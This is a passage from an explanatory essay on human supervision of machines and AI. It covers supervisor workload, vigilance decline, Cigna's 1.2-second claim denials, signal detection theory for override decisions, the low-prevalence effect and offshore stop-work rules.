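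The most doubtful assumption is that the clerk works at the same speed however long the queue is. People with a backlog tend to hurry, which keeps the queue short but makes their checks worse. A manager who measures only waiting times will not notice the decline.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a similar measure, *fan-out*, for the number of machines one person can run at once. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined it using two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its supervisor ignores it. *Interaction effort* is roughly the time the supervisor spends on it before it can be left alone again. Then

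fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort.

A robot that needs one minute of instruction and then runs alone for four has a fan-out of (1 + 4)/1 = 5. Each robot takes 20% of the supervisor's time, so five bring utilisation to 100%. If two robots then need help at once, one has to wait, and the supervisor never catches up. Fan-out is an upper limit, and a supervisor who needs spare attention should have fewer machines.

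In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood measured how many simulated robots one person could keep moving in a search of a maze. They gave each of eight people 18 robots, more than anyone could use. On average, people kept 1.5 robots moving at a time if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if they bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 if they planned a route around them. The last figure rose to 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. An employer who bases the number of machines per person on easy conditions may therefore set it much too high for hard ones.

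Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone, partly because people saw a robot heading for a dead end and stepped in early. They also suggest that interaction time grows with the number of robots, since the supervisor must work out which one needs help and remember what it was doing. Their results fit this, but they calculated interaction time from fan-out instead of measuring it directly.

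Catching mistakes is harder than keeping robots busy. The simulated robots never crashed, and a robot that moved steadily in the wrong direction could still count as active. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore included waiting time in the calculation for drones. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another one or has not realised that it needs help. In the paper's simulation, including these waits cut the number of drones one operator was predicted to handle by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay.

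In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain looked for the point at which operators' performance falls. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and on situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain proposed 70% utilisation as the threshold above which performance drops.

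The 70% threshold is a useful starting point, but the experiment had no condition between 12 and 16 missiles, so it cannot locate the threshold precisely. The queue formula also shows no sudden change at 70%. At that load, a case takes 3.3 times its review time to clear, which is fine for a payment that can wait until the afternoon but too long for a drone about to enter an airliner's path.

### Too little to do

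Giving supervisors very little work is not a safe way to prevent overload. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted for almost half the time.

Distraction did not always ruin their performance. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but kept returning to the task, and scored only 1% below the best. This approach works when a problem can wait until the operator next checks, but a pilot with seconds to respond could not rely on it.

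Research on this problem goes back to the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed signs of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. The pointer moved two steps at irregular intervals, twelve times in each half-hour, and the watcher had to press a key each time. In his 1948 results, people missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 27% to 28% for the rest of the two hours.

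Later experiments found the same *vigilance decrement*, in which people detect less the longer they keep watch. Warren Teichner's 1974 review found that at least half of the eventual decline usually occurs within the first 15 minutes. So a supervisor can become less reliable long before an ordinary shift ends, and well before feeling exhausted.

Psychologists disagree about why people detect less the longer they watch. One theory is that monotonous work gives people too little to think about, so their minds wander. The other is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended the second theory in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). They pointed out that people rate these dull tasks as hard work, and that detection falls more when the task is more demanding, for example when the display shows more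 events a minute. If boredom were the whole explanation, a busier display should reduce the decline.

But mental resources are hard to measure separately from the performance they are meant to explain, and people do report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on. Researchers also dispute what declines. Watchers may become worse at seeing the signal, or they may see it as well as before but want more evidence before they report it. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence of both, along with momentary lapses in which people missed even obvious signals. A single remedy is therefore unlikely to prevent the whole decline.

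It is also uncertain how far the laboratory results apply to experienced staff. In *Why Stop After 20 Minutes?* (2020), Buser and colleagues found no clear fall in detection when professional airport screeners examined X-ray images of bags for an hour, even without breaks. Searching a picture is more varied than watching a pointer, but real bombs are much rarer than Mackworth's double steps, and rarity itself makes people miss things.

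### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

An organisation can also keep up with a large volume of cases by making each review almost meaningless. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had done this. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", flagged claims where the test or treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. The company's doctors then signed the denials in batches.

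Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. Each medical director received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work, compared with more than 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, at one minute each. These doctors were not necessarily overloaded, because the process left them so little to do for each claim. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that having doctors review each rejection manually would mean hiring many more of them.

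Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company said it used PxDx only on claims for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already received. It said these denials made up less than 1% of all its claims, and most patients paid nothing extra. In a longer statement, Cigna added that it automatically paid 94% of the claims it processed this way, that medical directors reviewed the mismatches, and that the directors had no incentive to deny claims. Physicians could appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

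This reply is a fair defence of the matching, since a doctor may have little to add when a claim simply has the wrong code, and a quick denial that the treating physician can correct does limited harm. But the reply gives no figure for how long the doctors spent on each mismatch, and a doctor who does not open the patient's file cannot tell a wrong code from an unusual patient. Cigna refused to cover one man's vitamin D test even though the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. It upheld the denial on his first appeal and paid only after an independent reviewer found the test medically necessary, seven months after he had it.

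The reporting led to inquiries by regulators, and ProPublica later reported that a House committee had asked Cigna for documents. Policyholders sued in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors made the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also noted that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

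The ruling let part of the case continue, but it did not establish what happened at Cigna, because at that stage the judge had to treat the policyholders' allegations about the process as true. The policyholders did not counter Cigna's evidence that three of the six never had their claims go through PxDx, and the judge accepted it. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and that the company's decisions on the policyholders' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October as the date for their request to represent a wider class of policyholders. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

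### Limits on the workload

A cap on cases is the most direct protection against both long queues and hurried checks. US rules for medical laboratories limit people who examine cervical smears under a microscope to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Under the rules, 100 is a maximum and not a performance target.

The number has not been proven safe, and it may be too high where a machine helps. In 2013, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using computer-assisted screening average no more than 70 slides a day per person, citing evidence that people found fewer abnormalities at higher workloads. A cap also leaves some cases that the person cannot review. If the clerk's employer sets a limit of 42 payments an hour to keep utilisation at 70%, somebody else must check the other 12 or the software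 must hold them.

Minimum review times target hurried checks more directly, and some of the best evidence on them comes from colonoscopy. Barclay and colleagues (2006) compared 12 doctors by how long they spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the instrument. Those who averaged six minutes or more found growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. The slower doctors may have been more careful in general, but a randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues (2022) suggests that the extra time itself helps. Doctors in that trial found adenomas in about 37% of patients when they took at least nine minutes and 27% when they took at least six.

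A minimum time does not guarantee that people use it well. Sawhney and colleagues (2008) studied a hospital that required doctors to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope during a colonoscopy. Compliance rose from 65% to nearly 100%, but the doctors found no more polyps. A supervisor at a screen can wait out a timer even more easily, and someone who faces many permission prompts in a row from an AI agent may learn to do this. A minimum time would have ruled out the 1.2-second reviews at Cigna, but Cigna's doctors would also have needed the patients' files and a reason to read them.

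Relief staff help maintain vigilance. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. Under EU aviation rules, airport screeners should not normally examine X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without spending at least 10 minutes away from them. The screeners in the 2020 experiment detected about as much without breaks as with them, but those who had breaks reported less distress, so the case for a limit as short as 20 minutes rests partly on the screeners' welfare.

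Adding a second clerk also shortens the queue. If two clerks share the 54 payments an hour, the mean time to clear a payment in the same model falls from 10 minutes to about 1.25. Each clerk is busy only 45% of the time. The employer could give them other work to prevent boredom, provided they can drop it as soon as a payment arrives.

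## Penalties for false alarms and the decision to override

Even with enough time, a clear screen, the right skills and a short queue, a clerk still has to decide whether a payment looks doubtful enough to stop. If the company docks the clerk's pay for every correct payment stopped, the clerk has a reason to require stronger evidence before stopping one, and more incorrect payments will go through.

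*Signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1940s, separates this reluctance from the ability to recognise trouble. It starts from four possible outcomes.

| | Machine is wrong | Machine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor overrides | Hit | False alarm |
| Supervisor accepts | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of wrong payments that the clerk stops. The *false alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of correct payments that the clerk stops. A high hit rate alone proves little, since a clerk who stops every payment has a hit rate of 100%.

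### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the clerk could sum up all the evidence about a payment in one score for how suspicious it looks. Wrong payments score higher on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look normal. In the standard version of the theory, the scores of each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. *Sensitivity*, written *d'* and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. At a *d'* of 0, the clerk cannot tell wrong payments from correct ones.

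The *criterion*, *c*, is the score above which the clerk overrides, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A higher criterion means that the clerk requires more evidence. The two rates are then

*H* = Φ(*d'*/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d'*/2 − *c*),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formulas for working backwards from a person's record:

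*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. A clerk who stops 84% of wrong payments and 16% of correct ones has a *d'* of 2 and a criterion of 0. A colleague who stops 50% of wrong payments and 2.3% of correct ones also has a *d'* of 2, but a criterion of 1. The colleague is just as good at telling the payments apart and simply wants more evidence before acting.

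### The best threshold

The best criterion depends on how common trouble is and what each outcome costs. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, given everything the clerk has seen. If the payment is wrong, overriding gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is right, overriding incurs the cost of a false alarm and gives up the value of a correct acceptance. So the clerk should override when

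Overriding the machine has a higher expected value than accepting its output when *p* × (cost of a miss + value of a hit) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm + value of a correct acceptance), where *p* is the probability that the machine is wrong.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that this payment is wrong equal the odds before looking, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the payment is wrong than if it is right. The smallest such multiple that justifies an override is the threshold β. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the standard result, which in words is

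best β = odds against trouble × (cost of a false alarm + value of a correct acceptance) / (cost of a miss + value of a hit).

The matching criterion is *c* = ln(β)/*d'*.

Suppose 2% of payments are wrong and the clerk's *d'* is 2. The odds that a payment is correct are 98 to 2, or 49. Each miss costs the company £100, each false alarm costs it £1, and correct decisions count as zero. The best β for the company is 49 × 1/100 = 0.49. The criterion is then ln(0.49)/2 = −0.36, which gives a hit rate of Φ(1.36), or 91%, and a false alarm rate of Φ(−0.64), or 26%.

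Now suppose the company docks the clerk £10 for each false alarm and £20 for each miss. The clerk's best β is 49 × 10/20 = 24.5, and the criterion rises to 1.60. With the same skill, the clerk now stops 27% of wrong payments and 0.5% of correct ones. The company gains from an override whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 1%, but the clerk gains only when it exceeds 33%.

| Per 10,000 payments, 200 of them wrong | Threshold that suits the company | Threshold that suits the clerk |
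|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 183 | 55 |
| Errors missed | 17 | 145 |
| False alarms | 2,548 | 46 |
| Cost to the company | about £4,300 | about £14,600 |
| Docked from the clerk's pay | about £25,800 | about £3,400 |

A clerk who never overrode anything would lose £4,000, only slightly more than the £3,400 lost at the clerk's best threshold. The penalties therefore give the clerk little reason to check payments. The company would lose less by holding every payment, at a cost of £9,800, than by relying on this clerk.

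A manager who relies on common measures, such as the share of overrides that were unnecessary or the share of decisions that were right, could easily favor a clerk who costs the company more than three times as much. At the threshold that suits the company, 93% of the clerk's overrides turn out to be unnecessary and only 74% of the clerk's decisions are right. At the threshold that suits the clerk, fewer than half of the overrides are unnecessary and 98% of the decisions are right.

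The example assumes that every false alarm does equally little harm. In practice, 2,548 held payments would take up staff time and annoy suppliers, so the company's best threshold would probably be somewhat higher. The example also assumes that the clerk works out the threshold correctly, which people seldom do.

### How far people adjust

People change their criterion in response to rewards and odds, but usually by too little. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which square held more dots. On some trials, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. On others, participants read that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Either way, the best β was 3.

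The unequal rewards moved the typical criterion by 0.19 to 0.30, when the best shift was about 0.7. The unequal odds moved it by 0.55 to 0.75, when the best shift was between 0.76 and 0.95. So participants went roughly a third of the way in response to rewards and three-quarters of the way in response to odds. (The message overstated the odds, which were really about two to one, but participants got no feedback from which to learn this.)

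Locke and Robinson found a similar shortfall when they reanalysed an experiment in which people identified high and low tones. A correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low", so the best criterion was −0.4. The average criterion was −0.13 among healthy participants and 0.05 among people with anxiety or low mood, a slight bias toward "low", the answer that earned less.

Meyer and Kuchar cite the same pattern, known as *sluggish beta*, in studies of factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection. Stronger penalties do not necessarily correct it. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had little or no useful memory and a strong reason to avoid one kind of error. They still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, even when reprimanded after each one, and a personal financial penalty did not clearly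 help. Most seemed to prefer using weak evidence to following a simple rule that would have worked better. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that the shortfall also grows when the evidence is poor, in people with and without autism. A supervisor with a bad display should therefore rely most on costs and base rates, but is likely to underuse them the most.

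These results suggest that the worked example exaggerates the effect of changing the penalties. If the clerk's criterion moved three-quarters as far as theory prescribes for the odds and a third as far for the costs, the clerk would catch 37% of errors under the penalties and 62% under the company's own costs, compared with 27% and 91% in theory. These figures are a rough extrapolation, because the tasks had ratios of three to one, not a hundred to one. But they point to a danger for supervisors when trouble is rare and misses are expensive. Rarity is a reason for a high criterion and the cost of a miss is a reason for a low one, so people who respond more to rarity than to cost will set their criterion too high, even if nobody penalises them for false alarms.

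### Why people miss rare problems

The effect of rarity is especially well documented in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reviews this experiment and later work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

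*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report them. Their criterion, the measure of this reluctance, rose by a very large standardised difference of 1.80. Their sensitivity, or ability to recognise targets, showed no reliable change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons also had to be left out because they lacked the necessary data.

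Some of this shift is sensible. If errors in the clerk's queue fell from 2% to 0.1% of payments, a clerk using the company's best threshold would catch only 44% of them instead of 91%. The clerk would let through a larger share of errors but fewer in total, about six per 10,000 payments instead of 17. Similarly, a person with a *d'* of 3 and no bias misses 7% of targets when half the images contain one. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, that person should miss about half the targets when only 1% of images contain one, which is more than the 30% that people missed in Wolfe's result. The low-prevalence effect is a serious problem because missing a tumour or bomb does far more harm than taking a second look.

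Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Supervisors at work often get more lopsided feedback. If the clerk holds a correct payment, the supplier will complain within days, but a supplier who is paid ten times too much may stay silent.

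Kunar and colleagues tested feedback that emphasized misses instead of false alarms. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. The researchers falsely told one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its *d'* did not differ significantly. When the researchers gave people false feedback about both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. In another experiment, telling people about the medical importance of the task, which requires no deception, did reduce misses.

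*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher payments for rare targets helped too. Adding more checkers may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who work with the same low base rate may make the same errors, which a second opinion will not cancel out.

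Improving the machine therefore makes its supervisor less likely to catch each remaining error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that, as a result, checking AI output can take more work when the output is highly accurate. Whether total harm rises depends on the number of cases. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

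### A warning device and a supervisor in series

Many supervisors look closely at a case only after a warning device has flagged it. The device has its own sensitivity and criterion, and makes its own mistakes. A warning about a correct payment is a *false alert*. It becomes the clerk's false alarm only if the clerk then stops the payment. A clerk who investigates a false alert and lets the payment through has made a correct acceptance, though the investigation took time.

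Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a machine that decides whether to alert a person, who then examines the data, confirms or rejects the alert, and acts. Both see some of the same noisy information. Designers usually set the machine's threshold to give it the best balance of detections and false alerts on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best results for the machine and person together, because how the person monitors depends on how often the machine raises an alert and how much other work there is.

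The queue formula from the workload discussion illustrates the problem. Suppose the company processes 200 payments an hour, 2% of them wrong, and a warning program with a *d'* of 2 selects the ones the clerk sees. Each check takes one minute on average, and the clerk must finish it within five minutes of the alert.

| Program's setting | Errors flagged | Alerts an hour | Clerk's utilisation | Errors flagged and checked in time |
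|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 91% | 55 | 91% | 33% |
| Stricter | 80% | 27 | 46% | 75% |

At the costs used earlier, the generous setting is best for the program by itself. But it produces so many false alerts that the clerk gets to most of the real errors too late. With the stricter setting, the program misses more errors, but the clerk checks more than twice as many real errors in time.

Generous alarms make sense when the supervisor has attention to spare and can check each alert quickly. A common argument for them is based on trust. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* cites research indicating that false alerts usually damage users' trust less than missed problems do, which encourages designers to flag more cases. That may be right about trust, but it leaves out the time each false alert takes.

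A supervisor should also adjust the criterion to the device's output, requiring less evidence after an alert and more when the device is silent. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well a person and a device can perform together if the person does this perfectly. If each has a *d'* of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the device has a *d'* of 2 and the person 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, barely better than the device alone. In the experiments they review, people gave accurate devices too little weight and useless ones too much, and a pair could then do worse than its better member alone.

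The calculation assumes that the person and the device have independent information. In practice both often rely on some of the same data, so the calculation tends to overstate how well they perform together. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the supervisor and the organisation have the same costs and benefits. If the supervisor is penalised for false alarms, their costs differ from the organisation's, and they may reject a good alert for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

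### People checking AI output

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they distinguish a supervisor's sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct outputs, from *response bias*, the readiness to report an error given the evidence. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. A company whose supervisors miss errors should therefore find out which of the two is causing the misses before it pays for training or changes its penalties.

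Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, so somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before overrides can be scored. Suppose a recruiter moves a candidate up an AI system's ranking. The change may be a hit if fairness means similar selection rates for men and women, but a false alarm if it means ranking people strictly by test score. If the employer has not chosen a standard, the recruiter cannot know which overrides it will count as mistakes, and may decide not to override at all.

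In recent experiments, people readily overrode an AI but were poor at judging when they should. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. If keeping one's own answer counts as an override, the hit rate was 80% and the false alarm rate 66%, which gives a sensitivity (*d'*) of only about 0.4. These figures cover only disagreements, which are probably harder than the average case.

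Berger and colleagues compared giving people the AI's advice with a procedure in which the AI and one person judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person overruled the AI in 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong and 29% where it was right, a *d'* of about 0.5. So the tiebreakers were hardly better at telling good AI answers from bad ones. They did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and it was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. It suits tasks where all errors are about equally serious, but it could be a poor choice where the person is there to catch a few very serious ones.

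How an AI presents its output can also shift the criterion without any penalty. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to report the theme than people without AI. Overall accuracy and *d'* did not differ significantly, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the shift. Participants who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity but shifted just as much. A group that could explore the evidence with AI help but saw no recommendation kept about the same criterion as people without AI, though they took 48.5 seconds per decision, versus 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The experiment measured readiness to report a theme, not readiness to overrule the AI, and each person made only 20 decisions.

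Employers who test their staff's ability to check AI work need to count both the errors people correct and the true statements they wrongly change. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring such tests this way. A test that counted only corrected errors would reward people for distrusting everything.

### What removing the penalty leaves unchanged

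Removing the penalty for false alarms lowers the supervisor's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they override. It does not raise *d'*, their ability to tell errors from correct actions, so they will catch more errors but also stop more correct actions. The size of both increases depends on the supervisor's skill and the quality of the evidence.

| Clerk's *d'* | Under the clerk's penalties | Under the company's costs |
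|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% of errors caught, 0.01% false alarms | 89% caught, 58% false alarms |
| 2 | 27% caught, 0.5% false alarms | 91% caught, 26% false alarms |
| 3 | 67% caught, 0.5% false alarms | 96% caught, 10% false alarms |

With a *d'* of 1, the penalised clerk almost never overrides, as Woods predicted. If the penalties change, the same clerk stops more than half of all correct payments. The clerk needs a clearer view of the invoices, more practice or more time, but an employer who sees so many held payments might conclude instead that the penalty had been right. Raising *d'* from 2 to 3 at the company's costs would cut the bill for 10,000 payments from about £4,300 to £1,800.

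Removing the penalty for false alarms can also go too far. If the clerk were fined £20 for a miss and nothing for a false alarm, the clerk's safest course would be to stop every payment. The clerk's decision depends on the ratio of the two penalties, and to match the company's ratio of a hundred to one, a clerk fined £20 for a miss would need to be fined 20p for a false alarm. In practice, an override usually brings some trouble even without a fine, such as a form to fill in or an angry phone call. If the clerk minded that trouble as much as losing £1, the clerk would catch 71% of errors with 7% false alarms. No-fault policies, which promise not to punish people for unnecessary stops, therefore need not lead to constant stopping, but an employer who wants more overrides may have to reduce the paperwork as well as the fines.

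A lower criterion also gives no one a reason to look carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, keeping human checkers attentive becomes more and more expensive as the AI improves. Careful work changes the result only when the AI has made an error. Suppose careful checking raises the clerk's chance of catching an error from 30% to 90%, and the clerk gains £20 for each one caught. At an error rate of 2%, careful checking earns the clerk an extra 24p on average per payment checked. At 0.1%, it earns an extra 1.2p, and the company would have to raise the reward to £400 to bring that back to 24p.

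## Organisational backing: stop-work authority and no-fault go-arounds

Besides setting fines and bonuses, an employer influences whether other people act on an override, who decides when the work restarts, and whether a manager asks about the override afterwards. If the finance director reinstates every payment the clerk cancels, dropping the penalty for false alarms will not stop any of those payments.

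*Stop-work authority* is a policy that lets any worker halt a job they believe is unsafe. Airlines have a similar policy, the no-fault *go-around*, under which they promise not to punish pilots for breaking off a landing approach and climbing away to try again. Both policies mostly concern work that people do themselves, but researchers have studied whether people use these rights once they have them.

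### The offshore stop-work rule

The US rule for offshore oil and gas is section 250.1930 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. It requires companies to adopt a procedure with these parts:

1. **Stopping.** Anyone may stop work, or refuse a task, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.
2. **Complying.** Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in a safe and orderly way.
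3. **Restarting.** Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger is over or never existed. The company must record this decision in writing.
4. **Protection.** Workers must be able to stop a job "without fear of reprisal".

Companies must also teach the procedure to new arrivals and review it at every safety meeting. Everyone must know at all times who holds the ultimate work authority, even when several facilities are working together.

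The duty to comply is probably the most valuable part, because work stops before anyone has judged whether the stop was right. The protection is weaker at the restart. Work can resume even if the person who stopped it does not agree that it is safe, and the person who decides may also be responsible for keeping the job on schedule.

The rule covers only imminent danger, so a worker who notices several slightly worrying signs may not feel entitled to use it. It also gives workers the "responsibility" to stop, not just the authority, and a company could use that wording after an accident to blame a worker who carried on.

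The rule grew out of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the drilling rig above it exploded, killing 11 people. The presidential commission that investigated it described a survey from a few weeks earlier, in which 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The commission also found that a pressure test on the day of the explosion had shown signs of a leak, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and went on with the job.

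Protection from reprisals would have helped only with the fear of them. It gives people no reason to stop work on a well they believe is sealed.

After the disaster, the offshore regulator, then called BOEMRE, made an entire industry safety standard compulsory. It next proposed four additions, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarised in *BOEMRE Proposes Additional SEMS Program Requirements*. Companies would have to establish stop-work authority, name the person with ultimate authority, involve employees in the safety programme and give them a way to report unsafe conditions. The final text dates from April 2013.

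### How repair crews stop a job

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) summarises focus groups that Weber and colleagues (2018) held on what helps and hinders workers in stopping unsafe work. Workers were less likely to speak up if they feared other people's reactions, disagreed with others about the risk, or doubted that others would find them credible. Experience and job security also mattered. Written procedures and stop-work policies helped because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping. Support from managers and teammates also helped.

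Focus groups record what people remember and are willing to discuss, which probably favours dramatic confrontations. Havinga and colleagues instead watched ordinary work. Havinga spent three months at a water utility and rode along with six repair crews, who fixed burst mains, leaks and blocked sewers. Some operators worked alone and others in pairs with an excavator.

The crews stopped jobs all the time. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half the jobs that Havinga observed, and most days included at least one stopped job. They usually gave the job back to the dispatchers with a note on what the next crew would need. In the cases Havinga saw, they did this because:

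- another crew had better tools for the job
- the job needed more people
- the job would outlast the shift
- the repair would cut off many customers' water at a busy time, such as dinner
- the job was beside a railway line and nobody had arranged the required rail observer.

The operators saw these as decisions about how best to get the work done, not as safety decisions. New operators learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

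Havinga and colleagues counted every case in which a crew left a job unfinished or considered doing so, whatever the reason, so their count does not mean that the crews stopped dangerous work half the time. But handing over a job for lack of tools or time can also prevent an accident, since the next crew may have safer equipment and be less tired.

Written instructions had much less effect. Crews had to complete checklists before hazardous tasks and cancel the work if they could not meet a requirement. All but one crew said at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to meet. Some ticked it anyway, some left it blank and some put a cross beside it, but they all went ahead with the job in much the same way. They reasoned that the next crew would face the same problem, so stopping would only cause a delay.

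Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, at the railway line. The operator remembered the requirement and called the dispatchers without opening the checklist. Stopping made a difference because the company could send an observer.

### Assertiveness, policies and a second crew

Many employers try to make stopping easier through assertiveness training. Airlines included it in *crew resource management*, which trains crews to work together. Havinga and colleagues cite evidence that such courses can make people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises, but also reviews that did not find that crew resource management as a whole improves safety.

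One reason may be that speaking up depends as much on the listener as on the speaker. At the water utility, operators seldom had to be assertive, because dispatchers expected crews to return some jobs and did not ask them to justify it. One operator contrasted the company's "zero harm" motto with its practice: "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped work because they were tired and had not got into trouble.

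Havinga and colleagues conclude that employers should put more effort into giving workers another way to get the job done, but they did not test this advice and studied only one organisation. Their findings are also compatible with those of Weber and colleagues. A policy helps a worker who has to defend a decision to stop, and the repair crews rarely had to defend one. They carried on when a job was urgent and no other crew was free, and a written policy would not have given them a second crew. They were also reluctant to leave an open hole in the street or a customer without water.

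Backing a supervisor costs money even when nobody raises a false alarm. The accounts clerk would find it easier to pass a doubtful payment to a colleague who can phone the supplier than to cancel it. But the company has to pay for the colleague's time, and the colleague must be able to find out something the clerk could not. A colleague with the same screen and the same four o'clock deadline can't judge the payment any better than the clerk could.

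### The rule for breaking off a landing

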